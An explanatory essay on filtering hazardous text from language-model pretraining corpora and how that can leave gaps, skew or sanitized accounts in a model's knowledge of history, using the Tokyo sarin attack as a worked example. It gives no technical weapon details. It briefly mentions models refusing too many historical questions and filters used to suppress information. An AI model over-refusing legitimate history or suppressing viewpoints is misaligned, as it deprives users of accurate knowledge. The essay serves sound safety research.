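# Filtering hazardous content from pretraining data and its effect on a model's understanding of history

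## What is filtered, and what would count as distorting history

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen kinds of text from the corpus on which a developer trains a large language model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from trillions of examples to predict text one word fragment (or token) at a time. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Developers have long filtered for quality. Some now also filter for hazard, deleting text about weapons, hacking or violent extremism so that the model never learns from it. History books, court records and newspapers cover the same subjects, so a hazard filter can easily delete historical records too.

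### Where the filter acts

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts of how a corpus was built. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted these pages by topic into 24 groups and another scored their quality, and the developers decided how much of each topic and quality band to use. They added academic papers, code and encyclopedias, for a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. A short late training stage on selected text, called midtraining or annealing, used another 100 billion.

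The developers chose the proportions by training small models on different mixes and comparing their test scores. The mix that scored best gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web, which left a smaller share for all other topics combined. Even an unfiltered corpus is therefore not a neutral sample of the historical record, so a fair test of a hazard filter compares the filtered corpus with the same corpus before filtering.

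Hazard filtering is an extra step in preparing documents for training. In the pipeline described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for a model trained on English and Chinese web text, a classifier for sensitive content runs after the basic web filters and before duplicates are removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered both the main corpus and the annealing text. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two words from a blocklist of hazard-related terms and went straight into training. In one version of the pipeline, a classifier scored the rest for hazard. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic, scored every document and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more harmless text that the classifier scores as hazardous.

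Both teams kept or deleted whole documents, then added enough text that the filtered model trained on as much as the unfiltered one. If a developer replaces a thousand court reports with a thousand other pages, the corpus has less law in it and more of whatever the new pages contain.

A quality filter cannot replace a filter for hazardous content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering strategies, found that quality-based filters left most of the toxic text in place.

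A developer could also leave the text in and train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers filter instead because knowledge that a model never learned is harder to bring back than knowledge that later training suppressed, a contrast that Glarou and Jaggi (2026) draw in *DETER*. A model that refuses too many questions about history still contains that history, and its developer can retrain it to refuse less, but if the text was never in the corpus, there may be nothing to recover.

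### The targets and what they share with the record

Companies choose what to filter largely according to the harms they fear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons, often under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and nearly all list cyberattacks. Filters for ordinary crime, extremism and hate come mostly from separate work on toxic text.

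CBRN weapons are a large part of twentieth-century history, including gas in the trenches, Hiroshima, the state weapons programs and the treaties against them. Hazardous knowledge is usually measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. O'Brien and colleagues describe its biology questions as covering historical as well as technical and tacit knowledge, so a developer who tunes a filter until the model fails WMDP is, to some small extent, selecting for a model that knows less history. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely anyone can target the harmful part of dual-use content, meaning text that serves legitimate purposes and could also help someone do serious harm.

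The overlap is even closer for cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on closely intertwined knowledge. Documents about a famous intrusion, such as an indictment, the victim company's own account, or a reporter's reconstruction, explain the event by describing what the attackers did, and defenders read them to learn those details.

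*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tests whether models refuse legitimate legal work. The researchers searched more than 15,000 criminal rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and found only 648 longer passages containing a word from a standard list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, but many of these passages concerned sexual violence or insults. A filter that deleted every ruling with such a passage would keep most of the rulings but remove a disproportionate share of those on sexual violence.

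In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) offer the most useful vocabulary for extremism and hate. They call a page *toxic* if it promotes or enables harm and *topical* if it reports, analyzes or documents harm without doing so. An encyclopedia's history of American riots is topical, and an endorsement of terrorism is toxic. They apply the same division to crime, counting a page on cybersecurity awareness as topical and a guide to financial fraud as toxic. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the large web corpora and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 percent, so topical pages may well outnumber toxic ones.

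The division depends on a text's purpose, which is not always clear from its wording. Bengio and colleagues write that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and they list this among the standing difficulties of filtering.

### One event, five kinds of document

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush. A dozen people died that day, two died later, and nearly six thousand were injured, according to The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025). Japan executed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve other senior members in 2018.

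All of that is knowing *that* something happened, and knowing *why* it happened takes more. Japan Today reports that the authorities believe Asahara ordered the attack to deflect investigators closing in on the cult, and his failure to win office in 1990 may have pushed him to militarize the group. He preached that the apocalypse was coming and that murder could raise souls to a higher realm, and the Inquirer describes how disaffected young people, including doctors and engineers, took comfort in this. Knowing *how* means being able to make the agent and release it. A hazard filter exists to remove this last kind of knowledge, so a filtered model that cannot explain how to produce sarin is not distorting history.

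Historical accounts sometimes depend on facts about chemistry. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, the police treated a local man as the prime suspect, partly because he kept chemicals at home. The gas had put his wife in a coma. Nobody could have made sarin from the chemicals he had, and that fact is part of the history of the false accusation. A filter needs to catch a level of technical detail, and the presence of chemistry is a poor measure of that.

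Here is what a filter should do, then, with five sorts of document about the Tokyo attack:

- A news report should stay. It names the agent, the dead and the place, which is enough to trip a blocklist, and it teaches nobody to make anything.
- A trial judgment should stay too, though with more hesitation. Asahara's conviction covered thirteen major crimes, and a court has to establish who did what, and with what, before it can assign guilt. The finding on motive may therefore share a document with an account of production. If that account were detailed enough to follow, the right answer would be to cut the passage. A document-level filter has no such option.
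- Survivor testimony should stay without any hesitation. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved*, a Japanese government page, tells of Sakae Ito, who was on the Hibiya Line. Afterwards he was afraid to board a subway train, and his eyes still trouble him. There is no how in this at all. It does have a nerve agent, an attack and bodily injury, close together.
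- A policy study is harder. The part about recruitment, money and policing is what a reader most needs in order to know why. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who has covered the cult's crimes, told ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* that there is still much to learn about how it attracted followers. But such a study may also examine where the plot went technically wrong, and a diagnosis of failure can double as advice. The first part should stay and a detailed version of the second should go.
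- A technical paper on making the agent should go, and losing it costs the historical record very little. A paper on treating the casualties should stay, even though much of its vocabulary is the same.

Olmo 3 describes a similar problem with privacy. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement is a problem. The solution was to classify the type of document first, then ask whether that type is meant for the public. A similar step would probably save most news reports and testimony from a hazard filter. It would help less with the policy study, and hardly at all with the technical papers, because a dangerous paper and a harmless one can be the same type of document, and both are meant for publication.

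### Counting a filter's mistakes

*Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A *false positive* is a harmless document that the filter removes. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists high precision and high recall among the conditions that would make this kind of data curation more viable.

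The counts below are invented, but their shares of hazardous and topical text fall within the ranges Mendu and colleagues found for toxic and topical pages.

| | Hazardous | Topical | Other harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 240 | 150 | 10 | 400 |
| Kept | 60 | 450 | 9,090 | 9,600 |
| Total | 300 | 600 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 240 of the 300 harmful documents, a recall of 0.80. Of the 400 documents it flags, 240 are harmful, a precision of 0.60. F1 is 0.69, close to the 0.67 that Mendu and colleagues measured for one of their detectors on hate and violence. The filter wrongly flags 160 of the 9,700 harmless documents, or 1.6 percent.

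The result looks worse in the topical column, where the filter removed a quarter of the documents that report or analyze harm. Recall, precision and F1 would be the same if all 160 false positives had been recipes, because these measures don't distinguish between types of wrongly removed documents. Assessing the effect on history therefore requires looking at the topical column separately. How much the loss matters also depends on how many other documents contain the same information.

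### Gap, skew and sanitization

A *gap* is a fact or event that the model does not know because the filter removed the text about it. To find one, a researcher needs two models trained the same way, except that one's corpus was filtered. The researcher can ask both models simple questions, such as which group attacked the Tokyo subway and in what year. If the unfiltered model answers correctly and the filtered one fails, while both do equally well on similarly famous events that no hazard filter would touch, removal is the likely cause. With only one model, a gap looks much like the ordinary ignorance of a small model, and a refusal can make the two impossible to distinguish. The test also has to run without a search tool, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use information provided in context.

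Standard benchmarks are a weak substitute. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that include history and law, detects a gap in a model's knowledge only if one of its questions covers it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways "beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

*Skew* is a wrong sense of proportion or viewpoint, which can be present even when every answer is true. It arises when a filter removes some kinds of text more than others. Japan Today reports that the cult's successor groups are recruiting young people partly through posts claiming that Aum's crimes were misportrayed. Such posts need not contain any violent words, so a filter might delete the court judgments but keep the posts, unintentionally giving the cult's apologists a larger share of the corpus. Quiz questions will mostly miss this. A researcher would have to collect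 many open-ended answers from both models and count what they emphasize and whose version of events they follow.

The lost viewpoint can also be political. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, one annotator objected to a removal as the "loss of some political points of view". Skew can be deliberate, too. *Position* (2026), an essay on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that data filtering can be used to suppress specific information. Paired models would reveal the skew in either case, but not the motive.

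*Sanitization* keeps the event but removes its violence, its perpetrators or its victims' testimony, as in "In 1995 a chemical incident affected commuters in Tokyo." A model that produces this sentence would still pass a quiz on the date and place, so detecting sanitization means asking both models for a full account and checking whether each says who carried out the attack, who ordered it, how many people died and what the survivors still live with. For the Tokyo attack, the checklist could draw on a digital archive that the Public Security Intelligence Agency opened in February 2025. The archive includes photographs and the memories of bereaved families, and is meant to teach younger people about the attack, according to The Japan Times.

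Rewriting harmful text, like deleting it, can produce a sanitized account of history. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting such text instead of discarding it, in order to preserve historical facts. The same checklist applies to the rewritten version, because it can keep the facts but omit the testimony.

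## What the arithmetic of removal predicts

In the invented example above, three documents in a hundred were hazardous. Text that would help someone build a weapon is probably much rarer. If only one document in a thousand is hazardous, and the filter has the same recall and the same 1.6 percent error rate on harmless text, its precision drops from 0.60 to below 0.05, because there are now 999 harmless documents for every hazardous one. We can use calculations like this to predict much of filtering's effect on historical material before anyone trains a model.

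### Rare hazards, common mistakes

Call the share of hazardous documents in the corpus the *prevalence*, p. Let r be recall, and let f be the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. The filter correctly removes a share pr of the corpus and mistakenly removes a share (1 − p)f, so:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In an illustrative example, a filter with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate screens a million documents, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are hazardous. It deletes 950 of the hazardous documents and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 8.7 percent, so more than nine in ten of the deleted documents are harmless.

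A developer can move the threshold to reduce one error, but this increases the other. The middle row below is the case just worked out, and the rates in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
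| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 40 more hazardous documents and deletes 39,960 more harmless ones, or about a thousand for each hazardous one caught. A developer may accept this if they fear that a handful of documents could teach a model to help with a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues made roughly that choice. They preferred to over-filter so as to miss as little as possible, and their stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of the main corpus. A filter's precision can't exceed the prevalence of hazardous documents divided by the share of the corpus it removes, so if one document in a thousand had been hazardous, precision would have been 1.2 percent at best. The true figure was presumably higher, because their filter also targeted biology that is only a proxy for weapons knowledge.

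The base rate also explains why a developer might use two filters in a row. Suppose a blocklist flags every hazardous document and 8 percent of the harmless ones (again, invented rates). Hazardous documents then make up about 1.2 percent of what the classifier judges, twelve times their share of the corpus, so the same classifier has much better precision. This is still a problem for history, because the harmless documents that remain are the ones full of weapons vocabulary, and the classifier's accuracy on easy cases such as gardening pages doesn't improve its precision on them.

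Low precision by itself needn't hurt the historical record. If the 9,990 mistakes in the middle row fell evenly across all subjects, each subject would lose about 1 percent of its text, and probably no one would notice. But if 20,000 of the million documents concerned war, terrorism and crime, and half the mistakes fell on them, those subjects would lose about a quarter of their text.

Counts from web corpora make such concentration plausible. In FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus, Mendu and colleagues classed 0.3 percent of pages as toxic for hate and violence and 3.5 percent as topical, meaning that they report or discuss the subject. That is about twelve topical pages for each toxic one, compared with about six in raw Common Crawl. A million FineWeb pages would therefore hold about 3,000 toxic pages and 35,000 topical ones. A filter that caught 80 percent of the toxic pages and wrongly removed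 just 10 percent of the topical ones (both rates are invented) would delete 2,400 toxic pages and 3,500 topical ones. Mendu and colleagues also found that most of their own classifier's false positives were pages reporting a hateful or violent incident, which a historian would least want to lose.

### How many copies a fact needs

Deleting 90 percent of the documents that state a fact leaves 500 out of 5,000, but only two out of 20. If each document were deleted independently, there would be about a 12 percent chance of losing all 20. Real deletions are not independent; 20 documents that quote the same court judgment, for example, share its vocabulary, so a filter will tend to keep or delete them together, which makes the chance of losing them all higher than 12 percent.

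A model can also fail to learn a fact that some of its training documents still state. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a quiz question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. That is roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase added the same amount, deleting half the documents on a fact would lower accuracy by about three points, and deleting 95 percent would lower it by about thirteen.

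Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts simply because those facts are harder. In the experiment that matters most for filtering, they trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them.

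Filtering poses less risk to a small model's knowledge of obscure history than the raw counts suggest, because the model would have learned little of it anyway. The risk grows as models get better at learning obscure facts. Collecting more of the web would not help much, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by how many documents supported them in five separately built corpora, the rankings were nearly the same.

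Their counts are rough, though. In a sample they read by hand, only a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough to answer the question. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts. They paraphrased each fact in short passages and mixed these into pretraining up to about 1,000 times per fact. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions climbed steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. On that curve, a cut from 5,000 exposures to 1,000 would barely lower accuracy, while a cut from 300 to 30 would lower it a lot.

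The threshold of 300 exposures can't safely be applied to a modern model, because the curve comes from a model with 360 million parameters trained on 7.2 billion tokens. A thousand exposures in that corpus are as dense as about 800,000 in Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Density may matter as well as the count. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which models learned invented facts through many tiny updates, each of which faded unless the fact appeared again. Larger models, however, may need fewer repetitions.

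In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention of a person, place or thing. The number of passages that mentioned a question's subject and answer together predicted correct answers better than page views or the number that mentioned either one alone. Making the model larger helped with facts found in at least 100 passages but barely helped with rarer ones. Even so, the models learned some facts they had seen ten times or fewer and forgot others they had seen more than a thousand times.

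Given the result on joint mentions, filtering is especially likely to harm a model's knowledge of facts about weapons. To learn that Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, a model needs passages that mention both, and nearly all of these contain a word that belongs on any blocklist for chemical weapons. Thousands of pages about the cult's founding, election campaign or finances won't teach the model that fact. The relevant deletion rate is therefore the rate for documents that name the agent, which could be many times the rate for documents about the attack in general.

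Copies in other languages do little to replace the English copies a filter removes. Gaber and colleagues measured how much seeing a fact once in one language helped a model answer in another, compared with seeing it once in the language of the answer. It helped 0.9 percent as much between English and Arabic, 1.9 percent between English and Russian, and 5.9 percent in a larger English and Arabic model. They did not test Japanese, but if it behaves like Arabic, a large Japanese record of the Tokyo attack would do little to help a model answer in English after a filter had reduced the English record. Languages that share an alphabet and many names with English may help more, because Gaber and colleagues attributed the weak transfer to the two languages having no word fragments in common.

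A developer who notices a gap can resume pretraining on documents that contain the missing facts, but *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models trained this way learned little or nothing about people and places that had been rare in the original corpus. Search is a better remedy. In tests from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's technical report, a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The same developers note that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to write good queries. A model that has never learned of the Matsumoto attack has little reason to look it up when asked about the Tokyo attack.

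### Uneven deletion

So far the documents on an event have been interchangeable, but a filter is likely to treat them very differently according to kind. Take 1,000 documents about one attack, with deletion rates chosen for illustration:

| Kind of document | Before | Share before | Rate of removal | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 700 | 70% | 5% | 665 | 82.1% |
| Histories and judgments | 200 | 20% | 30% | 140 | 17.3% |
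| Technical | 100 | 10% | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 19% | 810 | 100% |

The share of each kind of document after filtering is its old share times the fraction of that kind that survives, divided by the fraction of all documents that survives. For news, that is 0.70 × 0.95 / 0.81, or about 0.82.

Cutting the technical documents from 100 to five leaves a mostly intended gap in the model's knowledge. The gap extends to history where a technical finding mattered historically, as the finding about the Matsumoto suspect's chemicals did. That finding might survive in the judgments and histories, but the filter also removes 60 of those.

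The balance between the other two rows shifts toward news. Before filtering, there were 3.5 news reports for each history or judgment, and afterward there are 4.75. News gains twelve percentage points of share even though the filter deleted 35 news reports and added none. These reports were mostly written in the days after the event, when reporters knew the casualties and the place but no court had yet ruled on guilt or motive. Early reports can also repeat police mistakes, such as the one at Matsumoto, that only later accounts correct.

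An audit that sorts documents only by broad type can miss sanitization within a type. Suppose that 50 of the 700 news reports quote survivors at length on their injuries, and that all 35 deleted reports come from those 50. The filter has then removed 5 percent of news reports overall, but 70 percent of those that quote survivors at length on their injuries.

A filter that deletes 90 percent of every kind of document, by contrast, leaves the shares at 70, 20 and 10 percent, so it causes no skew. But a fact that appeared in twenty documents now appears in about two, so heavy deletion causes gaps even when it is uniform. Uneven deletion causes skew even when little is removed. Readers can't work out which of these has happened from the total share removed, which is the number developers are most likely to publish.

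Developers can correct for some of this. In the annealing stage of one model, O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of scientific text stayed about the same. A developer could do the same for histories and judgments, but would first need the corpus sorted finely enough to count them.

It is less clear how much a shift in the corpus changes what a model writes. A narrow selection of text may have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave as though it belonged to the 19th century in general. But that experiment used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, and those examples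 all had the same slant. A rise in news from 70 to 82 percent, for one event among millions, is a much weaker influence.

### Whether a model can work out what is missing

These predictions assume that a model lacks the facts the filter deleted. It might instead infer them from the remaining text, as a reader can often guess a name under a censor's black bar. The filter would then fail at its safety purpose, but it would also do less damage to the model's understanding of history.

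In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this worry about censored knowledge by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away from it, the researchers added noise to the distances, and no training example identified the city. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then name the right city 56 percent of the time on average across five cities, and could also pick out a typical food of the place. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

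This shows that a model can combine evidence scattered over thousands of separate training examples. But it took about 5,000 examples per city, all on one narrow question, and Treutlein and colleagues caution that the ability was unreliable and that they had not tested it in pretraining, where the clues would be scattered among masses of irrelevant text. More importantly for history, GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris. It worked out that a new label referred to a familiar city, and a few distances are enough to locate a point on a map. No comparable data determine who ordered an attack or how many people died in it.

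Later research has found other ways that models combine what they learned separately. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain observations they meet later. Chaining facts is harder. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine two or more facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data. Chaining is easier for a model that writes out its steps. If a filter deleted every document saying that Japan executed the man behind the subway attack, such a model could still infer it from the facts that Asahara led the cult responsible and that Japan executed Asahara. This kind of inference can restore a missing connection between facts, but only if the facts themselves survive somewhere.

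Models trained only on old text can be used to test whether a model can infer what its entire corpus leaves out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several similar models about events before and after their cutoff dates. For events after the cutoff, the models gave the correct answer with the year 0.0 to 0.1 percent of the time, and at most 0.9 percent of the time when the year was ignored. Even these few correct answers appear to come from later text that leaked into the training data. The researchers traced two of them, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of long-running series that the library catalogue had dated by the first volume.

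The test is harsh for two reasons. These models are weak at history, and the best of them gave full correct answers on only 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff. Text from 1913 also contains nothing about the aftermath of 1918, whereas a corpus filtered for chemical weapons still contains memorial services, changes in the law and interviews that refer back to the Tokyo subway attack. A filtered model therefore has more evidence than a model trained on text from 1913, but much less than one with 5,000 measured distances. It will probably recover that something terrible happened on the subway, and perhaps who was blamed. I don't expect it to recover names, numbers or testimony that no remaining document contains.

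### The numbers still missing

The formulas are sound, but their inputs here are mostly invented. A real forecast would need the prevalence of hazardous text, a false-positive rate for each kind of historical document rather than one rate for all harmless text, and a count of how many documents state each fact before and after filtering. Researchers can estimate the first two by labelling samples by hand. The count is laborious, and even a perfect one would not establish what a particular model had learned.

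Part of the loss can be measured directly from the probability a model gives to historical text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese, trained on text up to 1840, on chronicles that narrate events year by year, and recorded the probability the model gave to the words in each year's entries. A lower probability suggests that the model saw less of that year's record in training. However, the paper also reports that models of older text gave lower probabilities to the later entries whether or not their training stopped at 1840, so style and subject can produce what looks like a gap in the training data. Testing a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one on the same history would remove most of that problem.

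Question-answering tests can then separate the effects discussed in this section. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) plots a model's accuracy against the number of times each fact has appeared in training, rather than reporting a single score, because a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. A researcher could draw this curve for a filtered model using facts that no hazard filter would remove, then plot the model's accuracy on facts about the Tokyo attack at their reduced counts. If those points fell on the curve, the lost copies would explain the lost accuracy. If they fell well below it, the removed documents would have contributed more to the model's learning than the ones that remained.

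## How well classifiers separate hazard from reports about it

Classifiers often mistake reports of hate and violence for hate and violence themselves, and published tests give a rough false-positive rate for such reports. There are almost no comparable figures for reports about weapons, because researchers have tested weapons filters mainly on scientific text. A filter that can distinguish a dangerous virology paper from a harmless one may still perform poorly on the history of a state weapons program.

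### Six ways to find weapons text

Chen and colleagues compared six methods of scoring a document for CBRN hazard:

- **Name matching.** A program measures how densely a document mentions names from a list linked to CBRN weapons.
- **FastText.** A small, very cheap classifier learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighboring words are typical of harmful text.
- **A finetuned classifier.** The researchers train a small language model further on labelled harmful and harmless text.
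- **A prompted classifier.** A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a set of written rules about CBRN content and judges whether the document breaks them.
- **Holdout loss, in two versions.** Two models try to predict the document's words. One has seen harmful CBRN text and the other is an ordinary model. If the first does much better, the document probably resembles that text. In one version the researchers finetuned the specialist model on harmful documents, and in the other they put such documents in its prompt.

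These methods would probably make different mistakes on historical text. A short news report on the Tokyo attack may name sarin in every other sentence, so name matching could score it above a long trial record that describes how sarin was produced. FastText has much the same weakness. The prompted classifier can exempt news reports if its prompt includes that rule. Holdout loss might do the least damage, because training on weapons papers does little to help a model predict a survivor's memories.

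Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless text by answering biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful text by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small finetuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers could tell hazardous content from reports about it.

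Those F1 scores are good, but they come from separating ordinary science from weapons-related science in a model's answers to exam questions. The test contained no news reports, court judgments or testimony. The scores are also a poor guide to precision on a real corpus, where hazards are much rarer. If half the test documents were harmful, and precision and recall were both 0.96, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2 percent on a corpus with one hazardous document in a thousand. Actual precision should be higher, because most text in a real corpus is much less related to weapons than chemistry is, but the F1 score isn't enough to calculate it.

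The classifiers' ranking was a poor guide to how filtering affected the trained models. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues ran the small finetuned classifier over everything and tried adding Sonnet, which had scored higher, as a second step. They then trained models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the models' scores on WMDP, but adding Sonnet raised them slightly.

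Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. In a generated answer to a WMDP question, the hazard is the whole subject of the text. In a real document, it may take up two paragraphs of a long paper, sit in a table, or depend on something the reader already knows. Rules that work on generated answers may miss hazards in real documents. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a model learns what counts as harmful better from labelled examples.

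This weakens the case for protecting historical material with a second, more careful classifier. In most two-step filters, the second step can only clear documents that the first one flagged. If Sonnet worked this way, it must have cleared documents from which the models learned hazardous knowledge. A developer could instruct Sonnet to clear news reports and court judgments instead, but would first need to test it on real examples.

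Chen and colleagues read samples of what their classifiers flagged in the real corpus and found that the samples matched the kind of information they wanted to remove. That is some evidence of good precision, but they gave no count, and reading flagged documents can't show how many hazardous ones the filter missed.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues published more about how they built their filter for biological hazards, and their numbers allow a rough estimate of its precision on real web pages.

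The researchers began with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing knowledge close to what a biological weapon requires. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their labelled papers. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and a document containing two of them went on to the next stage of filtering. The list includes "coronaviruses" and "subclinical case", so a history of a pandemic could easily be sent to that stage.

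They tested the blocklist on labelled documents that they had kept out of its construction:

| Test documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.3% | 98.0% | 0.73 |
| The same, plus web documents | 44.0% | 98.2% | 0.61 |

A first stage is meant to catch nearly all hazardous documents, and the blocklist missed only about one in fifty. The drop in precision in the second row is partly an artifact of how the added web documents were chosen. The blocklist had already flagged all of them, so every harmless one counted as a false positive.

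Llama 3.3 70B labelled roughly 8,500 of about 75,000 web documents flagged by the blocklist, or 11 percent, as hazardous. If the sample was representative and the labels were right, nearly nine in ten of the web documents that the blocklist flags are harmless. For the two main filtered models, the blocklist was the only filter applied to the main corpus of 410 million documents. It removed about 34 million, of which some 30 million were probably not the kind of text O'Brien and colleagues meant to remove.

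The second stage is meant to keep such documents from being removed. It uses a finetuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that classifies text. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for removal at 0.0105. If the score is an accurate probability, the filter removes even documents that are almost 99 percent likely to be harmless.

Long documents are more likely to be removed by mistake. ModernBERT can read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer texts into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. If each harmless chunk has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, so does a news article that fits in one chunk. A history book of 120,000 words fills about twenty chunks, so its chance of removal is 18 percent if the errors are independent. Trial records and reports of official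 inquiries are also long, and they are often the most reliable accounts of an event.

The training examples may also have taught the classifier to flag some history. The hazardous class includes the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP questions, and one of those questions asks why microbiologists and historians struggle to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The paper behind that question was probably labeled hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues also had a model rewrite every hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam or an article, because they worried that a classifier trained only on papers would do badly on other kinds of text. As a result, the classifier saw many articles about dangerous research labeled "hazardous". Its harmless examples were mostly general biology, with some law, economics and other subjects. Only the harmless web documents are likely to have included ordinary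 news reports about outbreaks.

O'Brien and colleagues published held-out scores for the blocklist alone. They did not measure the error rates of either stage on the actual training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. After reading samples of the removed text, they concluded that false positives were probably common.

A smaller test would be enough for history, and it would cost little compared with training a model. A developer could collect 450 harmless documents of each relevant kind (news reports, judgments, survivor testimony, policy studies), run the filter on them and count how many it removes. If the filter's true removal rate for one kind is 5 percent, a sample of that size will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it. None of the weapons filters described here has been tested this way.

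### Reports of hate and violence

The best evidence on news reports comes from Mendu and colleagues, who labelled pages safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. They classed 3.9 percent of FineWeb pages as toxic and 10.6 percent as topical. Most filters have only two classes, so they have to class a topical page, such as a report of a massacre, as either safe or toxic. Such a filter's effect on a model's understanding of history would depend largely on how it classed topical pages.

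Mendu and colleagues first wrote a long prompt for GPT-4 Omni, a large commercial model, and tested it on 491 web pages labelled by two experienced content specialists. It found 79 percent of the toxic pages, with a precision of 0.87. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity, found only 51 percent of the same toxic pages, with a precision of 0.80. The researchers attribute the low recall to the service's training, which focused on hate, sexual content and bias and covered other harms poorly.

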